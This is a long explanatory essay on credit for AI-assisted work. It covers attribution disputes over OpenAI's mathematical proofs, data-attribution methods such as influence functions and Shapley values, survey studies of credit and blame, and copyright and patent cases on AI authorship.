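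One result concerns how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Mathematicians can prove upper limits on the density by finding functions with certain properties, called Cohn–Elkies functions. OpenAI's paper applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to these functions. Steve Miller of Yeshiva University recognised this step. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) says OpenAI's paper presents the step as the first new idea, although it had appeared prominently in a 2016 paper that OpenAI did not cite. Miller and a collaborator wrote the 2016 paper, according to Scientific American. He still called OpenAI's result deeply impressive.

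Miller suggests that OpenAI may have been careless, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company can no longer tell where an idea came from. The second would be a poor excuse, because people helped to prepare the manuscripts and could have searched for earlier work. When Miller typed "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" into Google, the 2016 paper was the first result, though an hour later OpenAI's paper ranked above it.

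Miller is sure that OpenAI trained its models on his paper, because he sees no other explanation for the similarity. But his complaint doesn't depend on this, because a mathematician who rediscovers an argument on her own is still expected to cite whoever published it first.

The other complaint was mainly about publicity. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. OpenAI's model constructed the first group known not to be sofic. The key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute (2026), where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, says that the proof relies on a result of Kun's and another by Kun and Andreas Thom. Yet according to the original announcement, which Willison quoted, the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

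Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. He blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the misleading announcement. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". One can therefore credit Kun and Thom with essential ideas and still accept that the combination was new.

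OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. Taking responsibility for correctness doesn't answer a complaint about citations, since a correct proof can still use someone else's idea without attribution. On 16 August Miller wrote that he still had not received a reply.

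OpenAI declined to claim human authorship of the proofs, saying that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. That is an equally good reason to name the people whose arguments the proofs use.

Thom also wondered whether he had contributed to the proof in a way that no citation would show. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to extend his work with Kun. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered its training data or been available to the system that found the proof. An OpenAI researcher replied that they had not, an answer Thom later called misleading. He has not claimed he can prove the conversations were used, but he wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

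Authors usually cannot check whether their work was used to train a system. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) studied 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents and found that none gives developers a general duty to acknowledge the authors whose works they train on.

### Removing data and retraining

To give data authors a share of the credit for an output, we need some way of finding out whose work mattered. The standard approach is to remove a document from the training data, train the model again, and see what changes:

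effect of document *z* = error of the model trained without *z* − error of the model trained with *z*

If leaving a paper out of the training data makes the model worse at finding a certain proof, the paper helped. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this test the gold standard, but notes that running it for every document is infeasible.

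Measuring a training example's effect by retraining without it takes many runs. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can turn out differently, and one comparison may mislead. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. They trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, and did this 50 times, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. Pre-training a leading model once can take months.

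Removing a document can also have little effect because the model learns the same thing from other text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned this unusual construction, apparently from related ones.

### Estimating influence without retraining

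Researchers therefore use influence functions to estimate the results of retraining. Training on a document slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on that document. If the same adjustment would reduce the model's error on the answer we want to explain, the document gets a high score.

In the simplest version, the score is the dot product of two gradients:

score = ∇*L*(answer) · ∇*L*(document)

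Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for the answer is (3, 1). Paper A has the gradient (2, 1), so its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Paper B has the gradient (−1, 2), so its score is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. A small training step on A would make the model better at giving this answer, and a step on B would make it slightly worse.

More careful versions also correct for how the error curves as the weights change. Calculating this correction exactly for a large model takes too much memory and computing power, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which Sindlinger and colleagues say rarely happens.

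They tested three such methods on small models they had trained. For example, they removed the sentences containing reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", and trained a second model on the rest to confirm that the first had learned the pattern from those sentences. Then they checked whether the methods gave those sentences high scores. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern. In an earlier study they cite, of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

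Tracing a fact to its sources is harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so they knew exactly which documents had supplied each fact. A method called TRAK found the source about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but found fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 differently worded documents did. Matching distinctive words worked much better.

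Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was in a few words of each document, and that averaging over the whole document diluted it. When they changed the formula and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of the right documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. But mathematical ideas are harder to trace than invented facts, because a proof may use an idea without using any of the original author's words.

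Other recent results are discouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. In preliminary tests for *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), sources with higher scores were sometimes less useful, though the training sets were extremely small. Nobody can yet use these methods to reliably measure how much each author contributed to a leading model's proof.

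### Sharing 100 points among three parties

Builders and users contribute too, but most methods can't compare their contributions with those of data authors. *AME* (2026) notes that earlier work assumes all contributors are of the same kind. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, doesn't require this assumption. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

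Let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* can achieve by itself. With *n* parties, the share of party *i* is

(1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of *v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)

Suppose that a proof is worth 100 points and that it took a builder, the data authors and a user to produce it. Without the user, the builder and the data would have produced a partial result worth 60. Without the builder, the user could have read the literature and achieved 10. Every other group would have achieved nothing. There are six orders:

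| Order of joining | Builder adds | Data authors add | User adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, data, user | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Builder, user, data | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Data, builder, user | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Data, user, builder | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| User, builder, data | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| User, data, builder | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **45** | **15** |

The shares add up to 100. Measuring only how much would be lost without each party would give 90 for the builder, 100 for the data authors and 40 for the user, a total of 230.

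Now suppose that another company could easily have stepped in and built a model almost as good. Without the first builder, the data and the user would then reach 90 instead of 10. Nothing else changes:

| | Builder | Data authors | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other builder available | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Another builder could step in | 13.3 | 58.3 | 28.3 |

The builder's share falls by two-thirds, even though the builder made the same model with the same skill. So the Shapley value depends both on what a party did and on how easily others could have replaced it. This makes sense in a negotiation, since a user who can go to a competitor won't pay the first builder much, but it makes less sense for deciding how much praise someone deserves. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so each could have replaced the other, but we don't think much less of Newton because of Leibniz.

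Any one author of training data is usually much easier to replace than all of them together. Suppose two papers contain the same lemma, and a model needs only one of them for a proof worth 100. Removing either paper alone changes nothing, so both authors get zero under the removal test. Under the Shapley value, they get 50 each. If 1,000 papers contained the lemma, each author's Shapley value would be 0.1.

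The result also depends on how we group people, even when their contributions stay the same. Suppose we split the data authors in the original example into those who wrote about mathematics and those who wrote everything else, and the model needs both. Each group then gets about 31, so the data authors' total rises from 45 to about 62. The builder's share falls to 27.5 and the user's to about 11.

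### Why contribution is not yet desert

Even if we could measure contribution perfectly, we still wouldn't know who deserves credit. If we added the electricity company to the example as a fourth party, it would get a large share because nothing could be done without power, but nobody would praise it for the proof.

A measure of contribution can also miss people who deserve credit. Suppose a model learned the argument in Miller's 2016 paper entirely from a later survey article. Removing his paper from the training data would not change the model, and the survey might get a high influence score. Mathematicians would still expect a citation to his paper, because he and his collaborator published the argument first.

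People whose work trained a model deserve credit for a result when its quality reflects their skill and they were aiming at results of that kind. People who publish a new mathematical argument usually hope others will use it to prove more theorems. They have a good claim to credit when a model does so, even though they never imagined a machine would use it. Someone whose hotel review helped the same model learn English wasn't trying to advance mathematics, so they have no such claim to credit for the proof, though they may still have a case for being paid.

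## Do users deserve credit, and whom do people credit in practice?

The user of an AI system normally had no part in building it and wrote almost none of the text it learned from. If users deserve credit for a result, it has to be for what they do with the finished system, such as choosing the problem, explaining what they want and judging the output.

All of these can take skill. Suppose a model writes 20 attempted proofs of a theorem, and only one is valid. Someone who publishes an attempt at random has a 5% chance of choosing the valid one. A mathematician who can spot the errors will choose the valid one every time, so she deserves credit for the published proof being right. If a proof-checking program spots the errors for her, she needs less skill and deserves less credit.

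Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that authorship depends on whether someone's judgment and reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps they perform. Suppose two people each use 50 prompts to make a short film. One types "make it better" 49 times. The other notices halfway through that the villain is more interesting than the hero, rejects the plot the model keeps suggesting, and rebuilds the story around the villain. Only the second person meets Cao's conditions, which include being able to reject the system's default direction and take another.

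People can deserve some credit without meeting Cao's conditions for authorship. For example, a picture editor who finds the one great photograph among a thousand deserves credit for finding it, though not for taking it.

Users may also not know which choices were theirs. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the findings in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim et al., 2026) suggest that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of joint work but more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. *When No One Owns the Judgment* adds that even a full record of who influenced what isn't enough to determine whether the user should get less credit, because that depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a chemist loses little credit if a model picks the exact words of a paper, but a poet would lose a lot if it picked the words of a poem.

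### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can create an "achievement gap" at work, in which good results still come about but workers can no longer claim them as their own achievements.

In their view, an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if it owes more to the person and less to luck, and if it required more effort, time or sacrifice. Whether the person acted voluntarily can matter too. Automation threatens the first three of these. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm no longer does the planning, which was the more valuable part of the job. Companies buy machines partly to save effort, and the machines come between what the workers do and what the company produces.

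People who direct machines lose less credit. An engineer who designs a car and has robots build it still does the creative part, and so does a biologist who thinks of a hypothesis and has a model write the code to test it. But in Anthropic's biology laboratory, where AI agents propose hypotheses and people run the experiments, the scientists are a little more like the warehouse worker, though their work takes much more skill.

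Saving effort doesn't always make an achievement smaller. Danaher and Nyholm accept that finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. People can also use the time they save to do something harder. Scripter (2024) argues in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that the thesis is ambiguous. It could mean that automation may create some achievement gaps, or that automation may reduce people's chances of achievement on balance. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on what people do instead. A programmer who deserves a quarter as much credit for each program but writes ten times as many may deserve more credit overall.

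### The credit–blame asymmetry

AI may reduce users' credit without reducing their blame. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) point out that people can deserve blame for harm just because they were careless, but to deserve credit they have to make an effort, show talent or sacrifice something. A student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote has done none of these. But if the same student publishes a ChatGPT article that falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the lack of effort doesn't excuse it. This asymmetry also applies to builders. It is older than AI, but it matters more now that people can produce so much with so little effort.

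One objection is that the asymmetry comes from careless use of AI and needn't apply to every user. Someone who spends a month guiding a model towards a proof and checks every line has shown effort and talent, and has done what she could to avoid blame.

The standard for blame may also change. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that people who vet AI-generated text need to take extra care. If so, publishing it unread may be worse than publishing one's own draft unread. But as models become more reliable, trusting them becomes easier to excuse, just as we don't much blame someone for repeating an error from a good encyclopedia.

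People who expect to lose credit and keep the blame have a reason to hide that they used AI. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* reports that some people would have been embarrassed if their peers had known they used a coding assistant.

### Does a personalised model restore the user's credit?

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested how the public judges users. The 1,802 participants came from the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each read a story in which Robin quickly skimmed a blogpost and published it. In some versions, Robin wrote the post without AI, using information from the internet. In others, a standard model like ChatGPT generated it, or a personalised model with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated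 how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost by using AI, compared with writing the post without it. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
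| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

A programming error spoiled the Singapore data for the versions without AI. In the versions with AI, Singaporean participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

Robin therefore received less credit for using a standard model in all three countries in the table, and personalisation restored much of that credit. It may not have restored all of it, since Robin still received less credit in every country, though this remaining difference was never statistically significant. In China, the difference between the standard and personalised models wasn't significant either.

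Participants may have given Robin more credit when the model was personalised because Robin had written some of its training data as well as using it. One participant explained that the model relied on Robin's own work and that its output was "not statistically derived from the masses". This is only partly true, because a personalised model still gets most of its abilities from other people's text. Participants also can't have cared only about the effort Robin put into this post, because Robin did no more work on it with the personalised model than with the standard one.

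In every condition, participants gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. This is weak evidence that AI causes the asymmetry, because the same was true when Robin used no AI, and the researchers warn that the two scales may not be comparable. Better evidence is that using a standard model reduced Robin's credit but didn't significantly reduce the blame anywhere. In the United Kingdom it increased the blame, which the researchers hadn't expected. British participants, at least, seem to apply a different standard of blame when someone uses AI.

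### Writing with a colleague or with an AI system

Robin received less credit than someone who worked alone, but users get more credit than people who have a human partner. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) asked 155 IBM employees to imagine writing something at work with help. 77 imagined help from an AI system, and 78 imagined help from a colleague. They rated 18 possible divisions of the work on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with zero meaning equal authorship.

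| What the partner does | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the full text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Suggests a full text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

All the differences were statistically significant except those for new ideas and unrequested text. The scale divides credit between the participant and the partner, so someone who writes half a report gets more of the credit if an AI system wrote the other half than if a colleague did.

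The participants' reasons show that they had different ideas of credit. One said that the AI system wouldn't have written the article without the participant's drive, which is a claim about what caused the article. Another said that the point of attribution is to decide who gets paid, and that nobody pays machines or typewriters. Others mentioned the effort people make, or said that a human decides what to publish and has to answer for it. The scores therefore combine judgments about who caused the text, who owns it, who must answer for it and who deserves praise for it.

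Participants also cared more about who took the initiative when their partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague, rating its importance at 3.95 out of 5 versus 3.46. This makes sense if credit depends on who made the choices, because a user who receives a full text without asking for it hasn't chosen the topic. They cared less about how much an AI system wrote than about how much a colleague wrote, perhaps because a colleague has to put effort into writing. In its review of earlier studies, *Who Shaped What?* (2026) likewise concludes that people don't judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

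The results may not apply to the general public. Nearly a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs. The scenarios also began by describing participants as writing something, which may have led them to favour themselves.

People don't always act on these judgments. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) studied people who used AI to write postcards to a friend. According to He and colleagues' summary, participants who had text generated by AI didn't consider themselves its authors, but they were less likely to declare help from an AI system than help from another person.

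Others may claim credit by mistake. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution. They used a chatbot for some ideas and some sentences. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of remembering the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the participant had done both alone. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 31% of the time.

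Memory mistakes can also deprive users of credit they deserve. When participants had the idea themselves and used the chatbot to write the sentence, their odds of remembering the idea's source were 86% lower. A saved conversation is therefore much better evidence of what a user contributed than the user's memory.

### A tool that people hold responsible

People can call something a tool and still hold it responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could warn the driver, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or didn't. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant each were, on a scale from −100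 to 100.

| Change in responsibility when the assistant was active | Driver | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driver crashed | −28 | +47 |
| Driver avoided the crash | −43 | +137 |

The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver didn't. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points. Yet in every version, participants said the assistant was more like a tool.

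The researchers then gave 194 other people the story with a crash and a warning device that didn't use AI. Whether this device was active made no statistically significant difference to either rating. The contrast with AI is weak for the driver, whose rating still changed by 17 points, compared with 28 with the AI assistant. The researchers also didn't test whether people would credit a device without AI when the driver avoided a crash, which is where the AI assistant gained most.

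Giving the assistant more credit than blame may be reasonable, because its warnings can help prevent crashes but don't cause the ones they fail to prevent.

Klenk suggests that people might hold a tool responsible because systems that produce human-like text and images prompt them to respond as if an agent had made the output, even if they don't believe one did. This explanation fits a talking assistant better than a vibrating steering wheel, but participants judged the two alike.

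If the participants had used "tool" to mean something whose actions count entirely as its user's, they would have left all the responsibility with the driver. They evidently meant something looser, so we can't infer that survey respondents who call AI a tool would give the user all the credit.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which one party sets a goal and the other chooses how to reach it. In one story, an AI system tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack banks. Participants gave more blame to whoever did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI. If people assign credit the same way, they will give less of it to someone who types "prove this theorem" than to the model that finds the proof. But the story about Robin suggests that people may not treat credit and blame alike.

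### How descriptions of AI move credit between people

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that an AI system had generated, for $432,500. It described the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code Obvious had apparently adapted, or to the researchers who had invented the method.

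*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on this case, with participants recruited online. The stories used in the experiments involved four human roles: an artist who trains the system, a curator who selects the picture, a technologist who creates the learning algorithm, and a crowd whose work the system learns from. In the first experiment, participants who saw the system as more human-like also held it more responsible.

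In the second experiment, some participants read a story in which the artist used the AI system as a tool, while others read one that described the system as an artist acting by itself. Participants who read the second story gave the human artist less responsibility and the technologist more. Their division of money followed the same pattern, whether it was a prize or a fine. Talking about AI as an agent therefore moved some responsibility from the person using the system to the person who had created the algorithm.

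Under both descriptions, the artist came first, then the curator, the technologist and the crowd. By this standard, Barrat should have received something.

Epstein and colleagues say that they are reporting what people think, not who should be held accountable, and that this can help policymakers predict how the public will react. Their results show why the two questions are different. If both stories described the same events, the artist deserved the same credit in each, so at least one group of participants was wrong. But the researchers note that the second story changed what the system did as well as how it was described. Participants may reasonably have thought that the artist had done less. In that case, we can't tell how much credit a real artist deserves until we know which story is closer to what happened.

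## What do copyright and patent law say?

Under copyright and patent law, ownership normally starts with the author or inventor. Judges and officials have therefore had to decide who the author or inventor is when a machine did much of the work. Their decisions are more about ownership than praise, but they often depend on whether the machine was a tool.

### The photograph of Oscar Wilde

In 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without permission and argued that a photograph has no author, because a camera only records what is in front of it. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court ruled that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court did not consider crediting the camera or its manufacturer.

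The decision doesn't give photographers copyright in everything their pictures show. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a case about an AI-generated image, cites a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The photographer's copyright didn't cover the pose, the clothes or the church, since he hadn't created any of them. So someone who compares an AI system to a camera still has to say which features of the picture came from the user's choices.

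### Stephen Thaler's machines

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years testing whether a machine can be an author or inventor. On one copyright application, he listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of a picture and himself only as the picture's owner. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

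The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and applicants have to state the author's nationality or domicile. These rules make little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

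The court could rule against Thaler without disputing his application's claim that the machine made the whole picture. Copyright law is written for authors who can, for example, leave a surviving spouse, and a machine can't do that however good its pictures are.

Thaler had also built and operated the machine, and he eventually argued that this made him the author. According to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*, the trial court held that he had given up the argument by not raising it with the Copyright Office. The case therefore didn't settle whether builders can be the authors of what their systems produce.

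Thaler's patent applications named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an inventor must be human because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 under the Patents Act 1977. Thaler argued in the UK case that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court replied that this principle applies to physical property, not to ideas for inventions.

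The UK court added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", even though the machine and the inventions would have been the same. This gives applicants a reason to call an AI system a tool whether or not they believe it, so what they write on the forms is not good evidence of who did the work.

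### Do 624 prompts make someone an author?

Few applicants deny, as Thaler did, that they contributed anything. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with the AI system Midjourney. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time. When he found one he liked, he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

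The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused, the Office rejected his application, and he sued.

While the case was pending, the U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises its conclusions. Using AI to assist with a work doesn't prevent copyright, purely AI-generated material gets none, and officials have to judge the cases in between individually. Prompts alone aren't enough for copyright, because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". People can still own what they add, such as their arrangement of AI-generated pictures. In an earlier case, the Office let Kristina Kashtanova register the text and layout of a comic book but not the individual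 Midjourney images in it.

The report's conclusion about prompts depends on how much control they give users. The brief against Allen illustrates the limits of that control with the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes. Another prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears, but several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

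The brief also relies on older cases in which one person instructed another. In one, a woman told programmers what a program should do and how it should sort data, but she wasn't an author because she wrote none of the code. In another, a man who had assembled some maps told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. He could be the author because the printers only carried out his plan. The request to "sort the customer list" is much more like the first case, and a novelist's use of a printer is like the second.

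Allen put a lot of work into the image, but US copyright law doesn't reward effort as such. The Copyright Office also says there is no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. On that account, he was choosing among hundreds of finished images rather than gradually refining one. Allen concedes that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. Even if he loses the case, he may deserve some credit for his choice, as a picture editor does.

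His best argument is that copyright already allows for chance. Photographers get copyright in lucky shots, and a 1951 decision suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as their own. The Office answers that the slip would at least come from the engraver's own hand. It treats randomness as evidence of how much of the image came from somewhere other than the user, not as a bar to copyright. This seems right about the owl pitchers but is harder to apply to Allen. He wouldn't reveal his prompts, saying that it could be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office couldn't compare what he asked for with what he got.

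The brief also says the case doesn't concern newer systems, which have let people edit an image step by step in plain English since early 2025. Someone who keeps the figures, moves the light and changes one dress has more control than Allen had, and so has a better claim to the result.

Allen's case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). At the end of August, the timeline in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* listed no ruling.

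Ankit Sahni filed a similar suit in California on 8 May 2026. He had photographed a sunset and used an AI program, RAGHAV, to redo the picture in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. His claim may be stronger than Allen's, because he supplied the original picture as well as the instruction. He had earlier listed RAGHAV as a co-author, according to Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted ‘derivative’ work*. Managing IP's *Weekly take* reports that India's copyright office accepted an AI co-author in 2020 but threatened to cancel the registration a year later.

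### Instruments of human inventors

To be an inventor under US patent law, a person has to conceive the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working thing. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that adapted its test for joint inventors to people who use AI. Each named inventor had to have contributed significantly. Owning or overseeing an AI system wasn't enough, but building or training one to get a particular solution to a specific problem could be. That would have let a few builders qualify as inventors, but not those who train a general-purpose model without knowing about the user's problem.

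The Office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. The new version calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. Since an instrument can't be a joint inventor, officials no longer apply the test for joint inventors to a person working alone with an AI system. They ask only whether the person conceived the invention.

This is an official statement of the tool view, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the model proposes one that works. If a colleague had given her the same complete proposal, the colleague would be the inventor. Calling the model an instrument doesn't show that the chemist conceived the molecule. If she didn't, it has no human inventor, and nobody can validly patent it.

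The Patent Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so many users will get patents without anyone examining what the model did.

The two US offices use the word "tool" differently. The Patent Office calls every AI system an instrument and then asks what the human conceived. The Copyright Office says that AI can be a tool, but that Midjourney was not one when Allen used it because it determined too much of the picture. So the Copyright Office refused to register Allen's image partly because it thought the machine had contributed a great deal.

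### Britain's rule for works without a human author

Under British law, a picture or other work that a computer generates without a human author can still have an owner. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author.

This "author" has weaker rights than an ordinary one. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, rather than the author's life plus 70 years, and the "author" has no right to be named. By contrast, *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors claim authorship of their work even after selling the rights. Section 9(3) therefore comes close to separating ownership from credit, because someone can own a computer-generated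 picture without any legal right to recognition for it.

When someone asks a chatbot for a story, it isn't clear whether the user or the company that built the model makes the necessary arrangements. The best-known decision, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), favoured the game's maker. It concerned the images that an arcade pool game displayed as people played. The judge held that their author was the man who had designed the game, and that the player had contributed no artistic skill. But the designer had decided what the table, balls and cue would look like. The builders of a language model decide much less about any particular story, and the user may decide more than a player does.

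Section 9(3) also fits badly with newer case law, under which a work is original only if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A work with no human author could hardly meet that standard. In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on whether to keep the rule, clarify it or abolish it.

### Chinese courts and the user's choices

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for the user in a case much like Allen's. A man named Li had generated a picture of a young woman with the image model Stable Diffusion, and a blogger named Liu had used it to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li had made creative choices by selecting and ordering the prompts, setting the technical parameters, and revising both after seeing the first results. It held that he was the author and had used the model as a tool. Liu had to apologise publicly and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

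The court also found that the model couldn't be the author because it wasn't a person. Its designers weren't the authors either, because they had only made the tool. They hadn't intended to make this picture or decided in advance what it would contain. This argument from particular intentions works better here than it does against builders' claims to credit in general. Copyright in a picture covers that particular picture, so it makes sense to ask who decided its details.

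Li's prompts probably left as much undecided as many prompts that the US Copyright Office considers insufficient. The two authorities disagree more about how much of a picture someone must determine to be its author than about how image models work. But Chinese courts don't credit every user. A court in Zhangjiagang later rejected a claim over AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the claimant couldn't show enough original choices in making them.

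### Why builders rarely win

In 2019, a court in Shenzhen, China, ruled for the technology company Tencent after another website copied a stock-market report it had published. A program called Dreamwriter had written the report, but the court credited it to Tencent because the company's staff had chosen the data, the template and the conditions that triggered the writing. Tencent got the credit for how its staff used the program, which a sister company had developed.

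| Case or rule | Builder | User |
|---|---|---|
| *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* | Not considered | Author, because of his choices |
| *Thaler v. Perlmutter* | Raised the claim too late | The same person as the builder |
| US Copyright Office on Allen | Not considered | Author only of his own changes |
| US patent guidance, 2025 | Inventor only if they conceived the invention | Inventor only if they conceived the invention |
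| *Nova v. Mazooma* | Author of the game's images | Not an author |
| *Li v. Liu* | Not an author | Author |

Builders have weak claims under most of these rules because the rules concern a particular picture or invention, which builders seldom know anything about. Builders also have little reason to claim authorship, because a company that sells access to a model can make money without owning what its customers produce, just as a camera company can. In its terms of use, OpenAI assigns users its rights, "if any", in a model's output.

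If neither the builder nor the user qualifies, the law may recognise no author. Anyone can then copy the work, though it can still be valuable. When officials refuse to name a machine as the author, they are deciding who can hold a right, and they don't have to decide how much the machine contributed.

Copyright and patent law are even less help in deciding who deserves credit for mathematics. Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not its ideas, and US law doesn't allow patents on abstract mathematics. Since nobody can own a theorem, courts don't have to decide who proved it.

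## Who was credited when AI systems proved famous theorems?

Mathematicians credit people with proving a theorem by naming them as authors, citing their work and giving them prizes. In doing so, they assume that whoever found a proof can also take responsibility for it. Computer programs gave reason to question that assumption long before 2026.

### Computer proofs before 2026

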